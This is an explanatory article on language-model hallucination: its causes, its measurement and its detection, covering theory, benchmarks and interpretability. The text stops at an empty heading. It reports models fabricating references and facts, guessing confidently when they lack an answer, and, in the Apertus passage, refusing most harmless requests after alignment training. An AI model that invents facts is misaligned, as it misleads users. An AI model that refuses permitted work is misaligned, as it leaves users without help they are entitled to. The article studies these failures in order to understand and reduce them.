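# Hallucination in language models: causes, detection, and choosing among several candidate answers with a learned ranker

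## What hallucination is and how it is measured

In the study of language models, a hallucination is a fluent, plausible statement by a model that is false or that its source does not support. The word comes from psychology, where it means perceiving something that is absent. The analogy is loose because a language model produces true and false sentences by the same process. Readers cannot tell a hallucination from a correct answer by its wording, so those who do not already know the facts have to look them up. One remedy is to generate several answers to the same question, score each with a trained model, and return the highest-scoring one. Whether this helps depends first on what counts as an error.

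*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) divides hallucinations into two types. A factuality hallucination conflicts with real-world facts. The survey's example is an answer that credits Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone. A faithfulness hallucination conflicts with what the user supplied. In the survey's example, the user provides a passage that places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the model's summary places it in the region's mountain ranges.

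A summary that repeats a mistake in its document is faithful but not factual, and one that adds a true fact from elsewhere is factual but not faithful. Checking faithfulness requires only the document, but checking factuality requires finding another source, and sometimes no source addresses the claim. Huang and colleagues give the example of an answer that blames the Eiffel Tower for the extinction of the "Parisian tiger", an animal for which there is no evidence.

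Some writers use "hallucination" more broadly. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, include logical contradictions, and Huang and colleagues count an algebra error (going from 2x = 8 to x = 3) as a failure of faithfulness. Most of the tests below measure something closer to the narrower sense, which covers only false or unsupported statements.

### Why the same question gets different answers

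A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the network turns the text so far into a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This random draw is called sampling. The temperature *T* controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens.

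Suppose a user asks when a little-known bridge opened, and at *T* = 1 the model gives 1912 a probability of 60%, 1921 a probability of 30% and 1931 a probability of 10%, if each year is a single token. At *T* = 0.5 these probabilities become 78%, 20% and 2%. At *T* = 2 the probability of 1912 falls to 47%. As *T* approaches zero, the probability of choosing the most likely token approaches 100%.

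Ten runs at *T* = 1 would on average give 1912 six times, 1921 three times and 1931 once, each in an equally confident sentence. Later tokens also depend on those already drawn, so a run that starts from 1921 may go on to name an engineer who was working in 1921. Lowering the temperature makes the answers more consistent but does not necessarily make them correct. If the bridge opened in 1921, a model run at a temperature near zero would give the wrong year, 1912, every time. Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates models independently, tests ordinary models at a temperature of 0 and reasoning models, which write out working before they answer, at 0.6, unless the developer recommends another value.

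Selection uses this variation by sampling *n* answers to a question, called candidates. Ordinary code may then run rule-based checks on each candidate, such as whether a quotation appears in the document it cites, and discard those that fail. A ranker, which is a model trained to score candidates, ranks the rest, and the system returns the top one. This is called best-of-*n* selection. Some systems replace or supplement the ranker with a judge, which is a language model prompted to assess answers but not trained for the purpose. If no candidate scores well enough, the system can abstain and reply "I don't know". It cannot return a correct answer that is not among the candidates.

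### Accuracy, calibration and AUROC

The simplest measures count outcomes. Take three imaginary models, each facing the same 100 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong as share of all questions | Wrong as share of questions answered | Wrong as share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 30 | 10 | 30% | 33% | 75% |
| Model B | 50 | 10 | 40 | 10% | 17% | 20% |
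| Model C | 80 | 15 | 5 | 15% | 16% | 75% |

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. Over all questions, Model A has an accuracy of 60%, an error rate of 30% and an abstention rate of 10%. When a model can abstain, its accuracy and error rate need not add up to 100%, so it can lower one without raising the other.

Calibration measures how closely the confidence attached to answers matches how often they are correct. This confidence is a probability that either the model states or a separate program estimates. If a model gives ten answers with 90% confidence each and six are correct, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

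AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It depends only on the order of the scores. If three correct answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3, there are six pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The correct answer scores higher in all except 0.4 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

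Halving every score leaves the order and the AUROC of 0.83 unchanged, but it lowers the average confidence from 0.62 to 0.31, while the true share of correct answers is still 0.6. A score can therefore order answers well and still be badly calibrated. A system that picks the top candidate needs only the order, but one that declines to answer below a fixed probability needs calibrated scores. A score can also have a high AUROC because it separates easy questions from hard ones, and still be useless for ordering several answers to the same question.

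### Why two hallucination rates may not be comparable

Any of the last three columns of the table could be labelled "hallucination rate", and the choice affects which model does better. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to supply a missing reference for passages from biomedical papers. Claude Opus 4.8 fabricated a reference in 10.2% of its responses, the lowest rate of the 26 models, but it also declined 52.1% of the time. Of the responses in which it did offer a reference, 21.3% contained a fabricated one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on that measure, because it fabricated a reference in 13.0% of all its responses and hardly ever declined.

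The last column shows AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall across 42 topics. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* with 6,000 questions, and Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced that version in October 2026 with version 1.1, which has 3,000. Models answer without tools, and a judge (GPT-5.6 Luna, from OpenAI) grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the number of incorrect answers divided by the total number of incorrect, partial and unattempted ones. The rate therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one.

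Correct answers do not enter that fraction. Model C makes half as many errors as Model A but has the same 75% rate, because it also abstains half as often. Model C's accuracy is 30 points higher than Model B's, yet its rate is nearly four times as high. A 75% rate therefore does not mean that three in four answers are wrong. The rate is a fair measure of the tendency to guess, but a poor guide to how many false statements a user will meet.

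Other rates measure faithfulness to a given document rather than recall. Vectara, a software company, runs a leaderboard for how often models add unsupported statements when they summarise a document. It moved to a new dataset after models' scores had bunched together at the top of the old one. Artificial Analysis likewise dropped questions that had become too easy when it made version 1.1 of its benchmark, so most models score lower on that version than on the original even though they have not become worse.

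### Where leading models stand in late 2026

These are rates from Artificial Analysis on AA-Omniscience. The effort setting governs how much reasoning a model does before it answers.

| Model | Effort setting | Date | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | maximum | November 2026 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | maximum | late October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | high | late October 2026 | 11% |
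| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | high | late October 2026 | 4% |

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra behind only Claude Fable 5.2 on AA-Omniscience accuracy. But its high hallucination rate means that when it lacks the right answer, it usually gives a wrong one instead of declining to answer.

The test's net score runs from −100 to 100, rewarding correct answers, penalising wrong ones and counting abstentions as zero. If partial answers also count as zero, the net score is accuracy minus the share of all questions answered wrongly. On the tester's page, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest score, 54, and Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort is second with 48. Together with the rates in the table, these scores imply that Opus 5.5 gets about 65 questions in a hundred right and 17 wrong, while Carbon gets about 59 right and 5 wrong. Per hundred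 questions, Carbon gives roughly 7 fewer correct answers and 13 fewer false ones. That seems a good trade for medical questions and perhaps a bad one for brainstorming, where the user will check everything anyway.

The same arithmetic applies to Claude Fable 5.1, which had the highest accuracy on that page, 68%, and a net score of 46. About 22% of its answers must have been wrong, which makes its hallucination rate close to 70%, so the most accurate model also often guessed when it did not know the answer. When the original test came out a year earlier, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy and Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates. Even the best net scores were barely above zero. Scores on the two versions are not comparable, but the change in order suggests that a model's readiness to guess, which training tends to reward, depends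 on choices its developers make.

AA-Omniscience consists of single questions with short answers, and the model has no web access. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is closer to how people use chatbots. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding. Each conversation runs for three turns, with another model writing the two follow-up questions. Early errors can carry forward because the model's earlier statements become part of the text it continues. Models must cite a source in the text for each factual claim. An automated judge then searches the web for evidence and reads the full text of sources, since a real source may not support the claim it is cited for.

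In the first results, reported in The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest hallucination rate of any configuration, about 30%. Without search, its rate was about 60%. GPT-5.2 Thinking had a rate of 38.2% with search. Both developers have since released newer generations, so these rates are out of date. The effect of search on Opus, which roughly halved the errors but still left many, is more likely to last.

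### What has improved

Invented references were the best-known hallucination of the early chatbots. In 2023, William Walters and Esther Isabelle Wilder had the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT write short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. In the Stanford study *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2026), Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models and found that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricate citations, though some other models still do.

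The citation test was one of 50 well-known findings about language models that Queen and Zou repeated on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend to the size of the effect and called the finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained by September 2026. They found that 44% had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% persisted and 6% had grown stronger. Fabricated citations are among the expired findings, but hallucinations about niche subjects and invented software package names have only weakened. One of the effects that grew is the preference of model judges for their own output, which is a problem for any system that relies on a model judge to choose between answers.

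Topaz and colleagues report much higher rates. Across their 26 models, 55.4% of responses contained a fabricated reference, and the rate was 35.3% among the five models released in 2026. Part of the difference comes from the models, which were released no later than May 2026 and included small ones. The task was also harder. A model writing a literature review can choose well-known works to cite, but Topaz and colleagues asked for a reference for one particular sentence, with authors, journal, year and identifier, and allowed no web search. It seems that newer models have largely stopped inventing references when they can choose what to cite, but still invent them when a prompt requires one they cannot recall.

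Hallucinated citations now appear in scientific papers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 alone were hallucinated.

A model can also cite a real paper but get its details wrong. Topaz and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 named a real paper with a working identifier about equally often, in 76.6% and 77.6% of responses. Opus 4.6 listed the right authors in 78.7% of those references, but Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 28.7%. Across all the models, the usual mistake was to give the correct first author and invent the co-authors. A reader who only clicks the link to check that the paper exists will miss this.

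## Why training produces confident errors

Language models learn in two broad stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, with no labels marking which statements are true. In post-training, developers turn this base model into an assistant, for example by rewarding the answers that graders prefer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that the first stage pushes models towards false statements, and that the usual way of scoring models then rewards guessing. Three of the paper's four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.

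The first half of the argument holds even if every sentence in the training text is true. A model could avoid errors by only repeating that text or by replying "I don't know" to everything, but it would then predict new text poorly, which pretraining penalises.

### Generating is at least as hard as classifying

We can split a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts, V, and errors, E. We assume the training text comes from a probability distribution *p* that gives errors zero probability. The model is a distribution *p̂* fitted to a sample from *p*. Its error rate, err, is the probability that a text drawn from *p̂* is an error.

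The same model can also serve as a classifier. For any text, compute the probability that *p̂* assigns to it, and label the text valid if this exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues imagine testing this classifier on a mixture: half the items are valid texts drawn from *p*, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. They call the task "Is-It-Valid", and the share of items that the classifier gets wrong is errᵢᵢᵥ. Their Theorem 1 states that for any model,

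err ≥ 2 × errᵢᵢᵥ − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid texts, so the second term is small when there are many more invalid texts than valid ones. For the last term, let T be the set of texts that the classifier labels valid. Then δ = |*p̂*(T) − *p*(T)|, the gap between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution assign to T.

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. Each error that the classifier wrongly accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model produces that error with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice that share. For the valid texts that the classifier wrongly rejects, twice their share of the test equals the probability that training text falls below the threshold. The probability that the model's output falls below the threshold is the same to within δ. Valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's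 probability below the threshold, because there are only |V| valid texts and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest belongs to errors, and adding the two parts gives the theorem.

Suppose the training sample omits one person's birthday. One date is valid and 364 are errors. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. It is right about all the errors and wrong about the one valid date, so errᵢᵢᵥ is one half. T is empty, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

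### Why pretraining keeps the calibration term small

The bound is useful only if δ is small. Kalai and colleagues describe δ as a weak measure of miscalibration. It compares how often the model writes certain texts with how often they occur in the training distribution, so it does not measure how well the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, the average of −log *p̂*(*x*) over training texts *x*. Suppose a model gave T a total probability of 70%, but only 60% of training texts fell in T. Slightly scaling down every probability inside T, and scaling up the rest to compensate, would lower the loss. The slope of the loss under this rescaling is exactly δ in size. At a minimum the slope is zero, so δ is also zero, provided the network is flexible enough to make this adjustment.

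A small δ is easy to achieve. A model that gave every text the same probability would have a δ of zero while knowing nothing about the language. By contrast, a model that always replied "I don't know" would have a large δ, because it would put all its probability on a reply that is much rarer in ordinary text. Subtracting a large δ leaves a bound near or below zero, which rules nothing out.

An earlier version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions. The base model was well calibrated, and reinforcement learning made it less so. In a talk of the same title about this work, Vempala (2025) pointed out that the same post-training reduced hallucination, as one would expect from the theorem.

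### Facts that appear only once

Theorem 1 does not give the size of the classification error. For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues estimate it from the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. The idea comes from Alan Turing's estimate of the "missing mass", the probability that the next observation will be something not yet seen.

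Suppose the training text states a birthday 1,000 times, and 200 of those statements concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else. If we delete one of the 1,000 statements at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text no longer contains that birthday. We can treat the deleted statement as a new one from the same source, so about 20% of new birthday questions will concern someone the text does not cover. The model can only guess at these, and it will be wrong 364 times in 365. A base model that answers as often as its training text does should therefore get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

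In this ideal case, the errors concern birthdays that the text left out, not the 200 that it mentions once. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes an algorithm that memorises every fact it has seen, even once, and guesses uniformly about the rest. This algorithm is perfectly calibrated, and its error rate is almost exactly the singleton rate, so no proof could raise the bound by much. A real network may also fail to retain facts it has seen only once, which would add errors.

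The full bound (Theorem 3) has correction terms. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where sr is the singleton rate, *N* is the number of training examples, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question *c* allows. For birthdays the second term is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. The third depends heavily on the amount of data. If sr is 20% and δ is zero, a billion examples give a lower bound of about 19%, but a million give one of less than 8%. "At least 20%" is therefore the limit for very large training sets.

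Training cannot depend on answers it never encounters, so the proof can treat the missing birthdays as if they were drawn at random after training finished. No algorithm can beat chance at guessing them. The result assumes that answers are random and independent of one another, that each has a single written form, that test questions come from the same distribution as the training text, and that the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect false training text to lead to more errors. The predicted rate applies to a base model, before post-training changes how often it declines to answer.

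Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared. They first used bigram models, which predict each item only from the one before it, on lists of film facts such as actor, director and year. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The bound allows a slope below one because the models also became less calibrated as that share rose.

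Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned small transformer models, the type of network behind current chatbots, on invented biographies. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the training examples ten times in the last third of training cut hallucinations by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions held steady, though it would have kept improving slowly without the repetition. The large reduction may not carry over to chatbots. In two GPT-2 models, which share the left-to-right design of most chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination, and early repetition reduced it by only 8–10%. Miao and Kearns also counted hallucinations in text that the models wrote freely, and they suggest that repetition works by shifting output towards well-learned facts. That shift is not possible when a user asks about a specific, obscure person.

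### Which errors repeat across samples

Best-of-*n* selection works only if the candidates differ and at least one is correct, so the cause of an error affects whether drawing more candidates can help.

When a model lacks a fact, its guesses tend to vary. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday in day-month form, and only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. Such disagreement is a useful warning, but it doesn't help a ranker find the right answer. Ten uniform guesses would include the right date less than 3% of the time, and a ranker with no record of the birthday could not identify it even then. Guesses can also agree when the fact is missing. A model asked which country an obscure building is in may well name the same large country in most samples because that answer is common in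 general.

A poor model can keep giving wrong answers however many times it is sampled. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, although there is only one. Neither a majority vote nor a ranker could have picked the right answer from those ten. The question contained the information needed, but the model receives text as tokens (here D, EEP, SEE and K) rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, gets the count right by spelling the word out first.

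Some poor models do vary, however, and selection helps most when the ranker can use information that the generator cannot. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of", or the same sentence with "He", such a model uses only "out of", so it treats the two prompts alike. If the prompts are equally common, it will choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time. But if it splits its probability evenly, a few samples will almost always include the right ending, and a ranker that uses the whole sentence could pick it.

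Invented references are harder to classify. Books and articles usually appear in many places, so their singleton rate should be low, yet they have been a notorious source of hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that poor models may also be the cause here, since a neural network stores titles and authors less reliably than a database would. If so, looking references up in a database should catch errors that further sampling would not.

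The theory explains less about misread context. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, means landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. They leave such cases out because nothing in the prompt shows that the answer is wrong. Every candidate would probably share the misreading, and so would a ranker that sees the same prompt. Accidental slips, such as copying a figure from the wrong row of a table, seem more likely to vary between samples, so checking against the document could separate good candidates from bad.

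Finally, some errors come directly from the training text. A popular misconception may appear there thousands of times, so the model assigns it a high probability and tends to repeat it across samples. Post-training removes some of these errors, including common conspiracy theories.

### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

Post-training could in principle teach a model to decline whenever it would otherwise guess. According to Kalai and colleagues, the obstacle is how developers score the results. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. If a model's best guess has a 5% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.05 points on average and "I don't know" scores zero. A guess never scores lower than an abstention, and it scores higher on average if it has any chance of being right.

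OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates this with two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older model, o4-mini, scores two points higher on accuracy but makes nearly three times as many errors. A developer who compared the two models only by accuracy would choose o4-mini, the model that guesses.

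Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards to see how common such scoring is. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. They include the science test GPQA, the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that does not help the user scores 3 or 4, and a fair reply that may contain factual errors or hallucinations scores 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a reply with invented facts.

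Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but this does not measure hallucination either. A model that got every answer wrong and gave each one 0% confidence would have no calibration error.

The survey is good evidence about what leaderboards rewarded in mid-2025, but weaker evidence about why any particular model guesses, because it does not show how developers used the scores. Hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience also vary widely even though the developers of leading models face much the same public benchmarks, which suggests that the incentive is only part of the explanation. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question. In a trial on four leading models, a simple two-answer consistency check improved scores under this approach, whereas it had lowered them under ordinary accuracy scoring.

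*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on 270 coding requests that no correct program could satisfy. The models wrote ungrounded code in 54% of their responses and refused in 31%. In most of the rest, they found a legitimate way to help, such as correcting a misspelled name. Only one of 1,547 responses to similar but solvable requests was a wrongful refusal. The rate of ungrounded code ranged from 23% for the best model to 90% for the worst. Reasoning before answering was not enough by itself to produce refusals.

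Training a model to refuse more often does not solve this. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, describes how alignment training raised the smaller model's refusal rate on a set of mostly harmless requests from 3.6% to 81.5%. Yet the released models of both sizes answered more than half of short factual questions about real entities incorrectly and declined fewer than one in five. They had learned to refuse requests that looked unsafe, which is a different skill from recognizing when they lack a fact.

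According to earlier work that Miao and Kearns cite, fine-tuning a model on facts it has not already learned tends to increase hallucination, presumably because it rewards the model for answering beyond its knowledge. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) tested fine-tuning methods that fit the training answers to what the model already knows. One of them, Recall Rewrite, made models refuse more reliably when a question rested on a false premise or an invented concept.

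### What happens inside the model

In a study published in the Transformer Circuits Thread in March 2025, Anthropic researchers traced part of the mechanism that makes Claude 3.5 Haiku decline to answer questions. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and strengthened or weakened them to see how the output changed.

Their main example is an unknown name, Michael Batkin. Given plain text to continue, as a base model would be, Haiku wrote that he plays pickleball. When a user asked in a chat which sport he plays, it said it could not find a record of him. In the chat format, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. Features for familiar people and topics suppress them, which is why the model readily answers "basketball" for Michael Jordan. When the researchers strengthened the familiarity features on the Batkin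 question, the model named a seemingly random sport. When they weakened those features on the Jordan question, its reply sometimes suggested uncertainty.

This explains one kind of confident error. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one that he did not write. The familiarity features were weakly active because the model recognised his name, even though it had no correct title to give. Weakening these features enough made the model decline to answer. It declined without intervention when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

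The researchers acknowledge that they found only part of the mechanism. They had to change the features far beyond their normal strength to get clear effects, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the Jordan question. Other work supports their account, though. Ferrando et al. (2024) had already found internal directions that track whether a model recognises an entity, and used them to make it refuse questions about entities it knew. An undated forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, reports that adding Jordan's features to the Batkin question in a small Google model raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the top prediction.

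A language model's ability to recognise a name is largely separate from its ability to answer questions about it correctly. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tested this in four sizes of a Polish model, with questions about famous, obscure and invented people and places. Before the models began to answer, their activations separated famous names from real but obscure ones almost perfectly, with scores of 0.96 to 1.00. Yet under strict grading, the smallest model gave fully correct answers about none of the 42 famous athletes, and the largest about only 19.

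This may explain why training models to refuse has uneven results. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), researchers used examples of models' own hallucinations to train them to refuse. Models trained on errors unconnected with knowledge of the subject refused in only 28% of cases where the error drew on such knowledge. Training on the second kind of error raised the figure to only 33%, because the internal states behind those errors varied too much between subjects to provide a consistent pattern to learn.

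Models also invent answers more often for some kinds of fact than for others. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models about made-up subjects, so any definite answer was a hallucination. For each of 15 relations, such as landmark to country or company to chief executive, they measured how well a single linear formula converts the model's internal representation of a subject into that of the answer. Models tended to invent an answer instead of refusing more often for relations where the formula worked better, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84.

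Lu and colleagues suggest that such a formula yields a plausible answer even for an unknown subject. For example, when asked where the invented Tedoso Hall is, one model replied "United States". Their evidence is correlational, since they did not intervene on the mechanism. When models answered questions about real subjects, they were also more accurate on these same relations, so the structure that makes these guesses easy may also help models learn true facts.

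A familiarity signal computed before the answer begins is the same for every candidate, so it can help a system decide whether to answer but not which candidate to return.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Several theorems seem to imply that language models will always hallucinate. Kalai and Vempala gave the first version of the singleton bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). They noted the trivial fact that any model that gives every possible string some probability will occasionally produce a false one. Their theorem adds a minimum hallucination rate for calibrated models.

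*Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, 2026) shows that giving up calibration is not enough for a model to avoid hallucination. The paper defines a model's innovation rate as the probability that the model gives to statements outside its training data. It assumes that true statements are rare among all possible statements and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. A model that produces unseen statements then has almost no way to pick out the few true ones, so innovation leads to hallucination with high probability. More training data does not remove the problem as long as the model continues to innovate.

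The theorem relies heavily on the assumption that unseen statements are equally likely to be true. A model that has learned a rule can tell some unseen truths from falsehoods. For example, a model that has learned to add can write "17 + 38 = 55" without having read it. The theorem therefore describes arbitrary facts such as birthdays much better than it describes arithmetic.

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) proves a trade-off between hallucination and "mode collapse", in which a model produces only a narrow range of valid outputs. As Kalai and colleagues summarise this line of work, for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training data must either hallucinate or suffer mode collapse. Limits on computation also make some errors unavoidable for a model that always tries to answer. For example, no feasible program can decrypt a well-encrypted message without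 the key.

Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. They describe an easily built system that never hallucinates. It combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. OpenAI makes the same argument, and Vempala sees no reason in principle why post-training could not reduce the hallucination rate to zero.

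The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because the theorems apply to models that reproduce the distribution of their training text or make statements beyond it, while the reply concerns models that may decline to answer. The database would be reliable but useless for most questions. Nobody has proved that a broadly useful model must hallucinate at some fixed rate, but nobody has built one that declines exactly when it should. Evidence from inside models suggests that they are much better at recognising a subject than at recognising what they don't know about it.

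A system that samples, scores and withholds answers can have a different error rate from its generator. Theorem 1 applies to any distribution over texts, including the system's final output, but that output need not match the training distribution, so δ can be large and the bound weak. The theorem therefore does not rule out a selector that removes errors its generator could not avoid, if part of the system can distinguish false answers from true ones.

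## Detecting unsupported statements

A hallucination detector takes a question and an answer and scores how likely the answer is to be right. Most detectors also need the model's token probabilities, its internal activations, more samples from it, or documents to compare the answer with. This extra input largely determines which errors a detector can catch.

AUROC measures whether the scores put right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, sort the answers into bins by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

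ECE = Σ_b (*n*_b / *n*) × |conf_b − acc_b|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers with 50% confidence, of which 20 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 points and zero, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. A detector that scored every answer 0.65, the model's overall accuracy, would have an ECE of zero but an AUROC of only 0.5. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) measured both calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones in 80 models. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the models' rankings on the two measures were almost unrelated.

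### The model's own confidence

The score that needs the least computation uses the token probabilities that the model has already produced. Their product is the probability of the answer, so three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 give 0.43. The product shrinks as an answer gets longer, so detectors often average the log-probabilities instead, which here gives the equivalent of 0.76 per token. However, many commercial services do not show users the token probabilities.

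The main weakness of token probability is that it measures how likely one particular wording is. "It opened in 1912" and "The bridge dates from 1912" can make the same claim, so the claim's probability is split between them. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Xi and colleagues found that average token probability had an AUROC of only 0.64 for Qwen3-14B and 0.57 for Ministral-3-8B. Both are reasoning models, which often name an answer in their working before giving it as the final answer. This may be why the final answer's tokens have probabilities close to 1 whether or not the answer is right.

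Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced another method, which shows the model an answer and asks whether it is true. The score, called P(True), is the probability the model gives to the token "True". In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested a version whose prompt also lists other sampled answers and up to 20 solved examples. The basic version needs one extra pass through the model, and the fuller version also needs the samples. In both versions, a model that lacks a relevant fact has to assess the answer without it.

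Stated confidence needs no access to the model's probabilities. The user simply asks for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 15 models with 200 private multiple-choice questions, some of them deliberately unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. It used the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability, *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower scores are better. Guessing among four options and reporting 25% each time gives 0.1875 on average. A model that is right 75% of the time but always claims certainty does worse, at 0.25.

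The best two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guessing baseline. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, put nearly all its answers either near 25% or between 80% and 100%. Models still differ in newer results, where the same stated confidence can correspond to different accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave models questions about charts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 84%. Claude Fable 5 was also right 97% of the time, but its average stated confidence was only 89%.

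The way a model is asked for its confidence also affects how certain it sounds. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), in cases that called for uncertainty, a model expressed certainty 14% of the time when it answered in words and 80% of the time when it had to choose a number. Reasoning seems to help. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and the probability of being right for five reasoning models, compared with 0.48 for the others. However, confidence can correlate highly with the probability of being right and still be uniformly too high, and the reasoning models that Xi and colleagues tested were badly overconfident about obscure facts.

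One explanation is that a model's stated confidence reflects something other than the evidence for its answer. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), researchers showed models their own earlier answers and asked them to rate their confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In a separate step, the models chose whether to commit to the answer or abstain. The ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a similar result. In four models, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than a score based on the models' answer probabilities, but it still helped predict when they would abstain.

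### Agreement among samples

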